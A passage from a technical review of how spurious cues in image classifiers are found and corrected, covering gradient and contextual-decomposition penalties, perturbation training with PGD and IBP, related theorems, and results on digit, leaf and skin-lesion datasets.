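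In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for a narrower kind of cue, one that can make the network predict a class even when the object is absent. They used principal component analysis to find combinations of neurons that vary together within a class. For each combination, they started from a plain grey image and altered it until the combination responded strongly. If, for example, the new image showed a bird feeder without a bird and the network still confidently classified it as a hummingbird, the feeder was probably a harmful cue.

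A machine-learning researcher examined ten combinations per class, which took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in all. The researcher marked 337 combinations as spurious, and 322 of them, across 233 classes, remained after a second person checked them.

The second search used a stricter definition, a different network and more candidates per class, so its smaller total does not mean it was less thorough. It found the feeder for hummingbirds and graffiti for freight cars, which the earlier search had missed. Neither total includes all the cues in ImageNet, since both searches examined only a few candidates per class.

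Neuhaus and colleagues also confirmed their cues with real photographs. For each of 100 cues, they collected 75 pictures that showed the cue but not the object. Several networks classified bees on a feeder as hummingbirds, for instance. They kept only pictures that at least two of four networks misclassified, so the collection shows that such errors happen in ordinary photographs but not how common they are.

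### Automatic discovery in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods try to work without the human judge, and several use language models to name the cue. *SPELUNKA* (2026), which examines models that link images and text, first uses one model to caption every image. A language model then extracts the things each caption mentions, and the method merges synonyms such as "TV" and "television". This produces a table of what each image contains, which the method uses to search for unwanted associations with a given query.

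Captions can leave out important details. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) compared its own method with two captioning models at detecting known attributes in six labelled collections. It measured performance with F1, a score that falls with both missed and false detections and is 1 for a perfect result. The better captioning model averaged 0.58, and the paper's method averaged 0.72. The captions often used general words, such as "pattern" for a dotted pattern. Both captioning models were fairly old, so newer ones may do better.

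ConceptScope uses the internal features of CLIP, a vision transformer trained on images and their captions. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, translates these features into a long list of visual concepts, only a few of which are active in any one part of an image. For each class, the method hides the area where a concept appears and measures how much worse the image matches the class name. It also measures the match with only that area visible. A concept that contributes little to the match but is unusually strong in the class counts as a bias. In ImageNet, for example, about 75% of leatherback turtles are on a beach and only 15% are underwater.

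Choi and Lim tested ConceptScope on image collections with known cues, checking whether the ten images with the strongest response to a suspected cue contained it. All of them did on Waterbirds and CelebA. On NICO++, where each class has its own typical setting, 73% to 74% did, compared with 60% to 67% for the best earlier method. These figures do not count cues that ConceptScope missed. Because ConceptScope analyses the images rather than a particular classifier, a bias it finds may not affect a given network. For medical datasets, Choi and Lim recommend training the autoencoder on medical images.

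*CUBIC* (2025) also searches for cues with a model that links images and text. It beat an earlier method by 17 to 23 percentage points at naming CelebA's cues without a list of candidates. Its Waterbirds test with a list is easier, because the list contains only water and forest, so a random guess would be right half the time.

Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, look for cues in the weights of a vision transformer. They break its computation down into concepts and estimate how strongly each one feeds into the concept for a class. They count a concept as spurious if it has a strong connection to the class but is rarely active in images of that class. Their examples are graffiti for freight cars and feeders for hummingbirds, which match the earlier findings. They report only two classes and no error rate, so this shows only that the method can work. A person also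 still has to interpret the concepts.

The criterion can also mistake a common spurious cue for a causal one. Chen and colleagues classify a concept as "causal" if it has a strong connection and is often active in the class, so the grey square in Decoy-MNIST, which appears in every training image, would qualify. They try to avoid this problem by combining images from three collections, but a developer with a single source of photographs cannot do this.

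*Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (Kang, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) tests vision transformers by removing each of an image's 196 pieces, called tokens, in turn and recording how much the model's confidence in the correct class drops. One score divides the largest drop outside the object's bounding box by the largest drop inside it, so a value above 1 suggests a spurious cue. Removing a token avoids the choice of a replacement colour, which greatly affected the results for the agar.

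The method found watermarks in ImageNet, but it also produced false alarms because some bounding boxes were wrong or incomplete and some objects, such as ping-pong balls, were so small that the network had to rely on the surroundings. Kang and colleagues inspected several hundred high-scoring images to identify the causes, but they did not report an overall rate of false alarms. The method could also miss a cue that fills many tokens, such as the coloured half of an image, because removing one token leaves the rest of the colour in place.

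### From a discovery to masks and group labels

Once researchers know that patches are a problem, they still have to locate them in each image before they can apply a correction that needs a mask for every image. Outlining the patches in the ISIC photographs by hand would have taken a lot of work, so Rieger and colleagues wrote a procedure to find them by colour.

The researchers first used SLIC, a standard algorithm, to divide each photograph into segments of similar colour. A patch usually became a segment of its own. They then calculated each segment's average colour, as red, green and blue values and as hue, saturation and brightness. They selected the segments that differed clearly from typical light skin. Some patches stood out by their saturation and others by different values, so the researchers had to filter the images repeatedly.

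The colour filter made it unnecessary to outline thousands of patches, but some masks did not cover the whole patch. The filter could miss a patch close to skin colour, and on darker skin it might mark the skin itself. It also requires a cue with a distinctive colour, so it would be of little use for hair or for the scale of the lesion.

Singla and Feizi used a more general method to obtain masks, reusing the heat maps of the neurons that workers had judged. The workers saw five images per neuron, and the researchers applied their judgment to the 65 images of the class that activated the neuron most. This produced masks for 52,521 images. When other workers checked the judgments, they held for 95% of the neurons. In the extension to all of ImageNet, they held for 96% of the core features but only 87% of the spurious ones, so the masks were less reliable for the cues that a correction would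 need to remove.

A group label is only one value per image, such as "patch" or "no patch", but there can be too many images to label. Neuhaus and colleagues considered labeling the training images infeasible for all the ImageNet classes in which they had found a cue. Sorting the images by how strongly they activated the cue's neurons would speed up the work, but people would still have to check many of them.

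## Penalising the model's sensitivity to a marked region

The most direct way to use a mask is to add a loss term that grows when the output depends on the masked pixels. Ross and colleagues did this in 2017, using input gradients to measure the dependence, and later penalties differ mainly in how they measure it.

### The gradient penalty and its three terms

The full loss is

L = Σ_n Σ_k −y_nk log ŷ_nk + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

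where n runs over the images, k over the classes and d over the pixels. The label y_nk is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ_nk is the predicted probability. The mask A_nd is 1 where pixel d of image n is irrelevant and 0 elsewhere.

The first term is cross-entropy, the loss of ordinary training.

The second term, the gradient penalty, squares the rate at which the summed log probabilities change with each masked pixel. Pixels outside the mask add nothing to the penalty, so the network can still use the lesion or the digit.

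The third term, weight decay, adds up the squares of all the network's weights θ_i. Small weights make the output change more gradually with the input. Developers often include this term as a precaution against overfitting, but here the sensitivity penalty can fail without it.

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the last two terms. Ross and colleagues mostly used 1,000 and 0.0001, which made the first two terms similar in size.

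They penalised log probabilities because this worked best in practice, and the two-class case suggests why. Let p be the probability of one class and z the difference between the two class scores. The gradient of p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of z, so at p = 0.99 it is only 1% as large. A penalty on the gradient of p would therefore almost vanish for confidently classified images, however much z depended on the cue. The gradient of the summed log probabilities is (1 − 2p) times that of z, so at p = 0.99 its magnitude is still 98% as large.

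One alternative is to require large gradients on the relevant pixels, but nobody knows in advance how large they should be. Another is to delete the masked pixels. Ross and colleagues preferred a penalty because masks can be imprecise, and a penalty still lets the network use a masked pixel if doing so improves accuracy enough.

Only some of the images need masks. In one experiment, tiny colour images followed two rules at once, one about the four corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. Networks consistently learned the corner rule. Marking the corners with masks in about 1,000 images, 5% of the dataset, made them learn the other rule. Fifty masked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

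On the corner-square version of Decoy-MNIST, the penalty raised test accuracy from 55% to about 96%, the level the same network reached on digits without squares. Rieger and colleagues later repeated the test with a convolutional network, and accuracy rose from 60.1% to 99.0%.

Ross and colleagues also tried a version that needs no masks supplied in advance. They trained a network, masked the pixels with the largest gradients, trained again with the penalty, and repeated the process. On Decoy-MNIST, one repetition was enough to recover the accuracy on plain digits, but the last network had begun to use some of the squares again. A person therefore still has to examine the networks and choose one.

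### Penalising a contribution instead of a slope

An input gradient describes the effect of a tiny change to the patch, not how much the patch as a whole contributes to the prediction. Rieger and colleagues therefore used contextual decomposition, an existing method that splits the network's class scores g(x) into two parts:

g(x) = β(x) + γ(x)

The first part, β, is the contribution of a chosen group of pixels, and γ is the contribution of everything else. The method carries both parts through the network, layer by layer, so that they add up to each layer's normal output. Nonlinear layers mix the two parts, so the method uses a rule to divide the output between them, and β is therefore an estimate.

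The resulting method, contextual decomposition explanation penalization or CDEP, minimises

Σ_i Σ_c −y_ic log f(x_i)_c + λ Σ_i Σ_S ‖β(x_i,S) − t_i,S‖₁

where c runs over the classes, S over the chosen groups of pixels, and t_i,S is the importance that the group should have. For a patch beside a mole, the target is zero. On corner-square Decoy-MNIST, CDEP reached 97.2%, slightly less than the gradient penalty.

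The gradient penalty also takes extra time and memory, because reducing an input gradient by gradient descent requires calculating the gradient of a gradient. CDEP avoids this calculation by computing β in a forward pass, and it saves time and memory when a developer freezes most of the network and trains only the last layers. But when Rieger and colleagues trained the whole of a small digit network, CDEP was slower than the gradient penalty and used the most memory. One pass through the data took 17.1 seconds with CDEP, 11.2 with the gradient penalty and 4.7 with ordinary training.

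CDEP can also penalise individual pixels without penalising larger groups. Rieger and colleagues used this on ColorMNIST, where a single pixel reveals the colour but not the shape. They sampled pixels from the places where digits usually appear and penalised the contribution of each one. This raised accuracy from 0.2% to 31.0%, while the gradient penalty left it at 0.2%. A third method, which averages gradients over many points, reached 10.0%, but only by making the network give the same answer for every image. Of the three methods, only CDEP made the network use shape.

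### Penalising the last convolutional layer

For the sugar-beet leaves, Schramowski and colleagues used the loss of Ross and colleagues but took the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer rather than the pixels. Grad-CAM uses the same layer. The mask covered everything outside the leaf. They also weighted the classes to make up for the small number of healthy discs.

On the test images with replaced backgrounds, the penalty raised balanced accuracy from 50% to 82% when the fill was the average of the whole image, and from 81% to 87% when it was the average of the background. With the penalty, the saliency maps for infected discs highlighted small areas of the leaf, including the disease spots.

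The corrected network still depended somewhat on the background. Its accuracy on the original test images was 95%, down from 99%, and its accuracy in the other two tests was 87% and 82%. A network that ignored the background completely would give the same answers in all three tests, so its accuracy would not change.

One possible reason is that the penalty acts on the last convolutional layer, where each cell depends on a wide area of the image. A cell over the leaf can therefore also respond to the agar next to it. The penalty suppresses cells outside the leaf but does not stop earlier layers from carrying information about the agar into cells over the leaf. The maps cannot rule this out, particularly since Schramowski and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by looking at the maps.

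The penalty failed on the ordinary colour images made from the same data. None of the strengths tried, from 0.1 to 1,000, produced acceptable maps in all five training runs. Accuracy was 87% with the penalty and 89% without it, and the network still used the background. Schramowski and colleagues explain that the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths outside the visible range, where leaf tissue carries more information about the disease. A penalty can discourage a network from using a cue, but the image must also contain a good enough alternative.

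They also applied a penalty, this time on the pixels, to the source tags on horse pictures in a test with five kinds of object. The maps no longer highlighted the tag, but accuracy fell from 78% to 73%. The tag is a useful cue in the test pictures too, so without a test on horse pictures without the tag, the result does not show whether the network became better at recognising horses.

### Results on the skin-lesion images

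On the ISIC photographs, Rieger and colleagues compared the two penalties with ordinary training, using a pretrained VGG16 network and averaging three runs.

| Training | AUC, test images without patches | AUC, all test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, patched images left out of training | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| CDEP | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |

CDEP improved the AUC by 0.02 on images without patches, but simply leaving the patched images out of training gave half of that improvement. The remaining 0.01 may come from the benign lesions in the patched images, which CDEP could still learn from. The differences are small but probably real, since the standard deviation was below 0.006.

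This result is weak evidence against the gradient penalty. The penalty used so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to train on batches of 16 images, and they used a very low learning rate because training broke down at higher ones. They could not search widely for better settings. The network's AUC of 0.75 was well below that of ordinary training, which suggests that it had learned little about lesions.

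Heo and colleagues tested both penalties on a small convolutional network without pretraining, where the gradient penalty did much better.

| Correctly classified | Benign, no patch | Benign, with patch | Malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 55.9% | 96.5% | 79.6% |
| Gradient penalty | 67.1% | 99.0% | 63.2% |
| CDEP | 72.1% | 98.9% | 62.2% |

Both penalties reduced false alarms on benign lesions without a patch, but the networks also missed more cancers. A higher threshold for calling a lesion malignant would have a similar effect without changing what the network detects. However, the gap between benign lesions with and without a patch shrank from 41 points to 32 with the gradient penalty and 27 with CDEP. This suggests that the networks relied less on the patch, although the results varied a lot between runs.

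The masks do not cover rulers. In a rough count, Rieger and colleagues found a ruler or similar measure in 13% of the malignant images and 5% of the benign ones. Their saliency maps suggested that the network used rulers as a cue both with and without CDEP.

### Half-image digits and a conflicting figure

Heo and colleagues report 72.5% accuracy for the gradient penalty on the coloured-half version of Decoy-MNIST, compared with 14.5% for CDEP and 15.1% for ordinary training. The gradient-penalty network's accuracy on its worst digit was 46.2%.

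In an appendix table in the same work, the gradient penalty's best result is lower, at 64.1%, with 28.1% on the worst digit. Other penalty strengths give between 39.2% and 50.1%. The main results list the same two numbers for a different method, which gives more weight to groups with high loss, so one of the entries may be a copying error. The two results for the gradient penalty could also come from different amounts of weight decay, which the researchers tuned for this method. Either way, the penalty helped considerably but left more than a quarter of the digits misclassified.

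Heo and colleagues attribute CDEP's poor result mainly to the size of the cue, which is much larger than the corner square on which CDEP had succeeded. The larger cue makes the test harder, but it does not explain why the gradient penalty did so much better on the same images. For the photographs, Heo and colleagues note that Rieger and colleagues had used a pretrained network and different performance measures. Their own network was not pretrained, so that all methods had the same starting point.

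CDEP also failed on the colour images of sugar-beet leaves. With the background replaced, its accuracy averaged 67.9%, compared with 71.3% for ordinary training, and the saliency maps still highlighted mainly the agar. The gradient penalty raised the average only to 72.4%, but it raised accuracy in the worse class from 54.8% to 68.2%. Heo and colleagues applied this penalty to the pixels of a small network. Their result does not contradict the failure on colour images reported by Schramowski and colleagues, who used a larger network and judged success by the saliency maps.

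### A slope of zero at every training image

Whatever the value of λ₁, the gradient penalty measures the slope only at the training images. A test image may have a very different cue value, and the slope at one point is a poor guide to the output far from it.

Let s be the strength of a cue, with s = 0 in training images without the cue and s = 1 in those with it. Suppose the network's output depends on the cue as

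f(s) = 3s² − 2s³.

The slope is f′(s) = 6s(1 − s), which is zero at both s = 0 and s = 1, so the gradient penalty is zero for every training image. But adding the cue still changes the output from f(0) = 0 to f(1) = 1. All of this change happens between s = 0 and s = 1, where the slope reaches 1.5 at s = 0.5 but there are no training images.

The straight line f(s) = s gives the same outputs on the training images, but its slope is 1 everywhere, so it is penalised. Training can remove that penalty by bending the line into the curve, without reducing the cue's effect.

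This could not happen in the linear model with two weights, because its score has the same slope everywhere, equal to the cue weight. A penalty on the slope at the training images therefore also limits the cue's effect on all other images. A deep network can have a different slope at every point.

Smoothing f is one way to prevent the problem. Suppose the second derivative of f, which measures how quickly the slope changes, never exceeds M in size. If the slope is zero at both ends, it can reach at most M/2 in the middle, and the output can change by at most M/4. To guarantee a change of at most 0.1, M must be at most 0.4. The second derivative of the curve above reaches 6.

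CDEP does not have exactly the same weakness, because it estimates the patch's whole contribution. If it measured that contribution correctly at s = 1, it would detect the change from 0 to 1. But it also evaluates only the training images, so it offers no guarantee for cue values that do not occur in them.

### Theorem 1 and the cost of smoothing

Heo and colleagues studied this problem with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns probabilities to functions. Their function has two inputs, a core feature x₁ and a cue x₂. Each input has a length scale θ_i, the distance over which the function can change noticeably, so a longer length scale means a smoother function. The values of 1/θ_i² follow a gamma distribution with parameters α and β and mean α/β.

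The model receives the labels and the extra information that the slope along x₂ is zero at every training point, as if the gradient penalty had worked perfectly. Theorem 1 states that changing the cue by δ then changes the function by at least

f(x + [0, δ]) − f(x) ≥ (2δα/β) · Θ(x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵),

where Θ means "proportional to, up to constant factors". The right-hand side contains the factor α/β even though all the training slopes are zero. To make the function insensitive to the cue, α/β has to be very small, which means long length scales and a very smooth function.

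The proof relies on several approximations. It assumes that δ is much smaller than the distance between x₂ and the cue value of every training point. The theorem therefore applies to small changes at unfamiliar cue values, while the curve above shows a large change between two familiar ones. The proof also uses Bernoulli's inequality, (1 + u)^r ≥ 1 + ru for r ≤ 0, to replace powers with simpler terms. When it averages over the length scales, it treats a matrix that depends on them as constant.

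The inequality cannot hold as written for every set of labels. Reversing the sign of all the labels reverses the sign of f, and therefore of the difference on the left, so that difference cannot be at least some positive number in both cases. The theorem is more useful for showing that, when the slopes at the training points are zero, the remaining sensitivity grows with α/β.

A long length scale for the cue alone would solve the problem without affecting the model's response to the core feature. But image networks have no separate smoothness setting for the cue, and weight decay smooths the whole function, including its response to the lesion or the digit.

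Heo and colleagues illustrated this by training a three-layer network on points with a core feature on the horizontal axis and a cue on the vertical axis. A network that ignored the cue would separate the classes with vertical lines. With the gradient penalty but no weight decay, the boundary was almost vertical next to each training point but curved between points. Adding strong weight decay made it nearly straight.

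They also analysed a network with two layers of weights, a and W, whose slope along the cue is exactly zero at the training points. For a change Δx in the cue, they find that the change in output scales as

(‖a‖² + ‖W‖²) · ‖Δx‖.

The proof gives only an upper bound on the change, so small weights limit the cue's effect. The effect can still be small when the weights are large.

The leaf images show the same pattern. When the researchers added weak random noise to the background of the test images, the network with the gradient penalty averaged 71.6%, compared with 59.8% for the ordinary network. With the strongest noise, the averages were 56.1% and 55.8%. The penalty made the network less sensitive to small changes in the background, but on average it gave almost no protection against large ones.

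On the half-image digits, the gradient penalty had the drawback of making the network's gradients small on the digit as well as on the coloured half. The median gradient size on the coloured half was only 0.0023, but the median ratio of the coloured-half gradient to the digit gradient was 0.26. A network trained to withstand changes in the coloured half had much larger gradients overall, but its ratio was only 0.05, so it was less sensitive to the colour relative to the digit.

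On photographs of six ImageNet classes with masks from *Salient ImageNet*, the gradient penalty lowered ordinary accuracy from 96.4% to 88.3%. With noise on the spurious regions, the penalised network's accuracy was 82.2%, compared with 87.5% for the uncorrected network. The penalty reduced the drop caused by the noise from 8.9 to 6.1 points, but this improvement was smaller than the loss in ordinary accuracy.

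### Penalties from 2025 and 2026

Ghitu and colleagues changed the penalty so that it also covers the space around each training image. With m as the mask, their loss adds

λ · max over ‖ξ‖ ≤ ε of ‖m ⊙ ∇f(x + m ⊙ ξ)‖,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The term looks for the largest masked gradient that any change of size ε or less to the masked pixels can produce. For the curve 3s² − 2s³, a search up to 0.1 from the training values finds a slope of 0.54, and a search up to 0.5 finds the maximum of 1.5. If no slope in the search area exceeds some value D, changing the cue by ε can change the output by at most Dε. This limit applies only to the masked pixels, so the network can still respond strongly to the core feature.

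Finding the largest gradient exactly is impractical for a neural network. Ghitu and colleagues tried random sampling, a search by gradient steps, and a calculation that gives a guaranteed upper limit. They report an average accuracy gain of 6 percentage points over the best earlier methods, and improvements when only 20% of the training images had masks. The guarantee depends on ε, and removing a bright patch can be a larger change than the search covers.

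A second line of work applies such penalties to large vision transformers. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, create the masks automatically. A language model first lists visible features of each class, such as the wings and long beak of a bird. A segmentation model then finds these features in the images. The network's relevance map Φ, computed by a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers, should be close to 1 inside the resulting mask S and close to 0 outside it. The two penalties are

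−(1/|S|) Σ_{p in S} log Φ_p and −(1/|S̄|) Σ_{p outside S} log(1 − Φ_p),

where S̄ is the area outside the mask. A third term keeps the network close to its original predictions, because without it accuracy drops sharply.

Fine-tuning used only 1,500 images, three for each of 500 ImageNet classes. Averaged over four networks, accuracy on those classes rose by 7.3 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ordinary ImageNet models misclassify, and by 6.1 points on ObjectNet, which varies the background, viewpoint and position of objects. The gains were slightly larger for the 500 classes left out of fine-tuning, at 8.0 and 6.5 points, so the networks had not just learned corrections for particular classes.

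Elisha and colleagues also fine-tuned the transformer ViT-B with one term at a time removed from the loss. Its accuracy on ImageNet-A was 16.1% before fine-tuning and 24.1% with the full method. Accuracy was 19.1% without the penalty on the area outside the mask, and 24.1% without the reward for using the concepts. On this test, most of the benefit came from discouraging reliance on the background, as in the original gradient penalty.

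They conclude that concepts make better masks than whole objects, but the evidence is less clear. In their comparison, ViT-B reached 26.1% on ImageNet-A with concept masks and 24.1% with object outlines. Elsewhere in the same work, its score with concept masks ranges from 24.1% to 27.8%, which is a wider spread than the 2-point gap between the two methods.

On synthetic images that vary an object's position, rotation or size, ViT-B gained 5 to 12 points with the new method, compared with 1 to 5 points for two older gradient-based methods, including Ross and colleagues' penalty. None of these tests contains a known cue such as a patch, so they measure general robustness rather than how completely the method removes a particular cue. The relevance maps also matched the objects more closely after fine-tuning, but the loss had trained the model to produce that match.

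Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, tested whether better saliency maps indicate better behaviour. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added one of three cues: a coloured square in a corner, a background type that matched the label, or a colour cast over the whole image. They then trained a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer with penalties on the saliency map, and tested both models on images where the cue was random.

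Penalties on the map improved its agreement with the object's outline by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on images that showed only the object raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The penalties were more competitive for the colour cast, which remains on the object when the background is removed, but their gains were still small and inconsistent. Dembinsky and colleagues also chose each penalty's strength using the model's accuracy on the images with random cues, so a developer without such images could expect even smaller gains.

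## Changing the marked region during training

Perturbation training changes the pixels inside the mask, keeps the label, and trains the network on the result. A network that has to give the same answer whatever the patch beside a mole looks like cannot use the patch. The gradient penalty measures only the slope at each training image, whereas perturbation training can test large changes, such as replacing one shade of grey with another.

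### Counterexamples from a person's corrections

The simplest version adds edited copies of images to the training set. Schramowski and colleagues describe CAIPI, a procedure in which a person corrects a model's explanations one image at a time. The program selects an image, predicts its label and shows which parts the prediction relied on, according to LIME. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the person marks that part. The program then makes c copies of the image with the same label but a different value in the marked part, adds them to the training set, and retrains the model. Because CAIPI only changes the training data, it also works with models that have no gradients.

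Schramowski and colleagues tested the edited copies on Fashion-MNIST images with grey squares. They simulated a person who marked exactly the square in each image, and made copies of every training image with random values in the square.

| | No correction | 1 copy per image | 3 copies | 5 copies | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training accuracy | 97% | 93% | 92% | 92% | 89% |
| Test accuracy | 48% | 82% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

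Adding one copy per image gives most of the gain, even though the original images stay in the training set and half of all squares still match the label. No square in the original images conflicts with the label, but once the copies are added, a network that relies on the square misclassifies a large part of its training set, far too many images to memorise easily.

The replacement value has to come from a source that does not depend on the label. One option in CAIPI is to replace the marked part with the corresponding part of another training image of the same class. This would do nothing for Decoy-MNIST, where every 3 has the same light grey square.

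### Training against the worst change

Random copies may miss the changes that affect a network most. Heo and colleagues therefore train the network to withstand the most harmful change to the masked pixels. Their objective is

minimise over θ: Σ_n [ ℓ(f(x_n), y_n) + η · max over ‖ε‖∞ ≤ κ of ℓ(f(x_n + ε ⊙ m_n), y_n) ]

The first term is the ordinary loss. In the second, ε is a change to the image, and multiplying it by the mask m_n confines it to the marked region. The condition ‖ε‖∞ ≤ κ means no pixel may change by more than κ. The inner "max" selects the permitted change with the highest loss, and the outer "minimise" adjusts the network to lower that loss. The constant η sets the weight of the second term.

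How much of the cue's effect this objective detects depends on κ. For the curve 3s² − 2s³ from the previous section, the gradient penalty was zero even though adding the cue changed the output from 0 to 1. If κ is 0.1, the worst permitted change moves the output by only 0.028, so this objective would hardly detect the effect either. If κ is 1, it detects the full change.

Nobody can calculate the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Heo and colleagues tried three approximations.

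Adding random noise takes the least computation. For each image, the program draws several random patterns, adds each one to the masked pixels, and averages the resulting losses. It does not search for the pattern that raises the loss most.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches step by step for a harmful change to the masked pixels. At each step, it calculates how the loss responds to each masked pixel, moves each one slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any that has moved by more than κ. Heo and colleagues used seven steps. The search can end at a change that is more harmful than similar ones but not the most harmful of all, so a network that withstands it may still fail on other changes.

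Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives each masked pixel a range from x − κ to x + κ and calculates the resulting range of every neuron, layer by layer, instead of searching over possible changes. Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its lowest possible value is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and its highest is 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. At the output, IBP combines the lowest score of the correct class with the highest score of every other class, and the network trains on this combination. If the correct class's score is still the largest, no permitted change can alter the answer.

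To keep this guarantee, IBP often computes wider ranges than necessary. For example, if two neurons always equal each other and take values between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but IBP treats them as independent and gives a range from −1 to 1. Such errors accumulate from layer to layer, so Heo and colleagues recommend IBP only for small networks. They widened the range gradually during training, starting from zero.

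### Theorem 2

Theorem 1 of Heo and colleagues suggested that a gradient penalty needs a very smooth function to work away from the training images. Their Theorem 2 gives a different condition for perturbation training. It uses the same statistical model, with a core feature x₁, a cue x₂, and α/β as the measure of how quickly the function can vary:

|f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂)| ≤ 2C · (α/β) · δ_max · f_max

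Here δ_max is the largest change in the cue and f_max is the largest output. The new quantity, C, measures gaps in what training has covered. It is the largest distance, along the cue, from any possible input to the nearest covered input, where an input counts as covered if the network's loss on it is below a small threshold.

Suppose the cue can take any value from 0 to 1, and the network is reliable only at the training values 0 and 1. The value farthest from both is 0.5, so C is 0.5. If perturbation training makes the network reliable up to 0.3 away from each training value, C falls to 0.2 and the bound shrinks in proportion. A developer can limit the cue's effect by covering more cue values, without making the whole function smoother.

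In Heo and colleagues' two-dimensional example, training with IBP produced nearly vertical class boundaries without the strong weight decay that the gradient penalty needed.

The theorem is less useful as a guarantee for images because a masked region with a thousand pixels has too many possible values for anyone to measure C. Even at C = 0, low loss at every input allows small differences between outputs, so the bound can hold only approximately.

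### Proposition 1: why many pixels are harder than few

Perturbing a large region raises another problem, which Heo and colleagues demonstrate for random noise with a linear model. The label y is a number, and each of D masked pixels equals y, which gives D copies of the cue. The single core feature equals y plus a random error with variance 1/K, so a higher precision K means a more reliable feature.

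Perturbation training adds independent noise with variance 1 to each masked pixel. The model predicts y as a weighted sum of the features, with weights that add up to 1 to keep the prediction on the right scale. Because the masked pixels are interchangeable, each gets the same weight w, which leaves 1 − Dw for the core feature. The variance of the prediction error is then

D·w² + (1 − Dw)² / K.

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives Kw = 1 − Dw, and therefore

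w = 1/(D + K), weight on the core feature = K/(D + K), total weight on the cue = D/(D + K).

For K = 10, the cue's total weight is 0.09 with one masked pixel, 0.62 with 16, and 0.90 with 90. With the 1,176 values in half of a 28 by 28 pixel colour image, it is 0.99. The noise makes each pixel unreliable, but the model can average the pixels, and independent errors largely cancel. The average of 1,176 noisy values has a typical error of 0.03, compared with 0.32 for the core feature. This is one reason the coloured half of an image is harder to correct than a small square in the corner.

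Stronger noise helps, but its typical size must grow with the square root of D. Bringing the cue's weight back to 0.09 with 1,176 pixels would take noise about 34 times as large. It is more practical to add the same random amount to every masked pixel. Averaging over the pixels then does not cancel the noise, and the total weight on the cue is 1/(1 + K), or 0.09, for any number of pixels. Replacing a whole coloured half with another colour also changes all the masked pixels together.

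The proposition does not directly apply to the other two approximations. In the linear model, the worst change moves all the pixels in the same direction, so their effects do not cancel, and the output changes by κ times the total weight on the cue. PGD has difficulty finding such a change in a deep network, and IBP's ranges are too wide.

Ghitu and colleagues argue that methods that limit changes in the output become weaker as the region grows, because their bound on the cue weights increases with the square root of the number of masked pixels. But in their proof, only one pixel changes at a time. The square-root factor disappears if all the masked pixels can change together, as in Heo and colleagues' objective.

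### Results on digits, leaves and skin lesions

The table gives Heo and colleagues' results, averaged over three runs. Training times are for the skin-lesion images, relative to ordinary training.

| Training | Half-image digits, average | Leaves, worst class | Skin lesions, worst group | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.1% | 54.8% | 55.9% | 1 |
| Gradient penalty | 72.5% | 68.2% | 60.2% | 2.3 |
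| Random noise | 29.5% | 64.5% | 55.2% | Not reported |
| PGD | 67.6% | 78.5% | 64.4% | 4.9 |
| IBP | 68.1% | 73.8% | 64.2% | 2.2 |
| PGD and gradient penalty | 96.9% | 76.7% | 67.5% | 7.0 |
| IBP and gradient penalty | 96.9% | 80.1% | 65.2% | 3.5 |

Noise helped little on the half-image digits, as expected from the proposition. PGD and IBP did much better, but each still misclassified nearly a third of the images. Adding the gradient penalty to either method reduced the error to about 3%, with accuracy of at least 95.0% on the worst digit.

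Noise was more useful on the leaves. Heo and colleagues suggest that small changes are enough to remove the cue in the agar. The leaf test also suits these methods because it replaces the background with a constant colour, so any method that steers the network away from the background should do well.

Random noise in the background is a harder test. With the weakest noise, the network trained with PGD and the gradient penalty averaged 69.8% accuracy, slightly less than the network trained with the penalty alone. With the strongest noise, it averaged 67.5%, about 11 points more than the other network. However, its accuracy in the worse class fell from 67.2% with the weakest noise to 50.8% with the strongest.

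The gains on the skin lesions are smaller. PGD with the gradient penalty raised accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered accuracy on malignant lesions from 79.6% to 70.4%. A 29-point gap in accuracy remains between benign lesions with and without a patch. CDEP leaves about the same gap, but its network missed more cancers.

On the photographs from six ImageNet classes, combining PGD with the gradient penalty gave 94.6% accuracy, and 93.8% with noise on the spurious regions. Compared with the uncorrected network, accuracy was about two points lower without noise and six points higher with it. The penalty alone had reduced accuracy in both cases.

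Heo and colleagues write in their appendix that IBP is ten times faster than PGD, but the times in their table differ by a factor of only 2.2. PGD is slow because it calculates a new gradient for every step of the search. IBP gave similar worst-group results on the skin lesions in less than half the time, and it held up better when the researchers erased the patch from test images.

Ghitu and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with their own penalty, which limits the slope throughout a neighbourhood of each image. On the leaves, the version with guaranteed bounds reached 82.3% in the worst class, compared with 76.0% for IBP and the gradient penalty. On the skin lesions, the corresponding figures were 71.5% and 70.9%, while a version that samples the neighbourhood at random reached 78.2%.

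The researchers also found that, on digits with corner squares, the accuracy of the older methods fell quickly when weight decay moved away from its best value, but hardly changed with the share of images that had masks. This weakens the claim that perturbation training makes strong smoothing unnecessary. The new version with guaranteed bounds needed no weight decay on these digits, but its accuracy dropped rapidly when the researchers changed the number of layers.

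### Why the combination works

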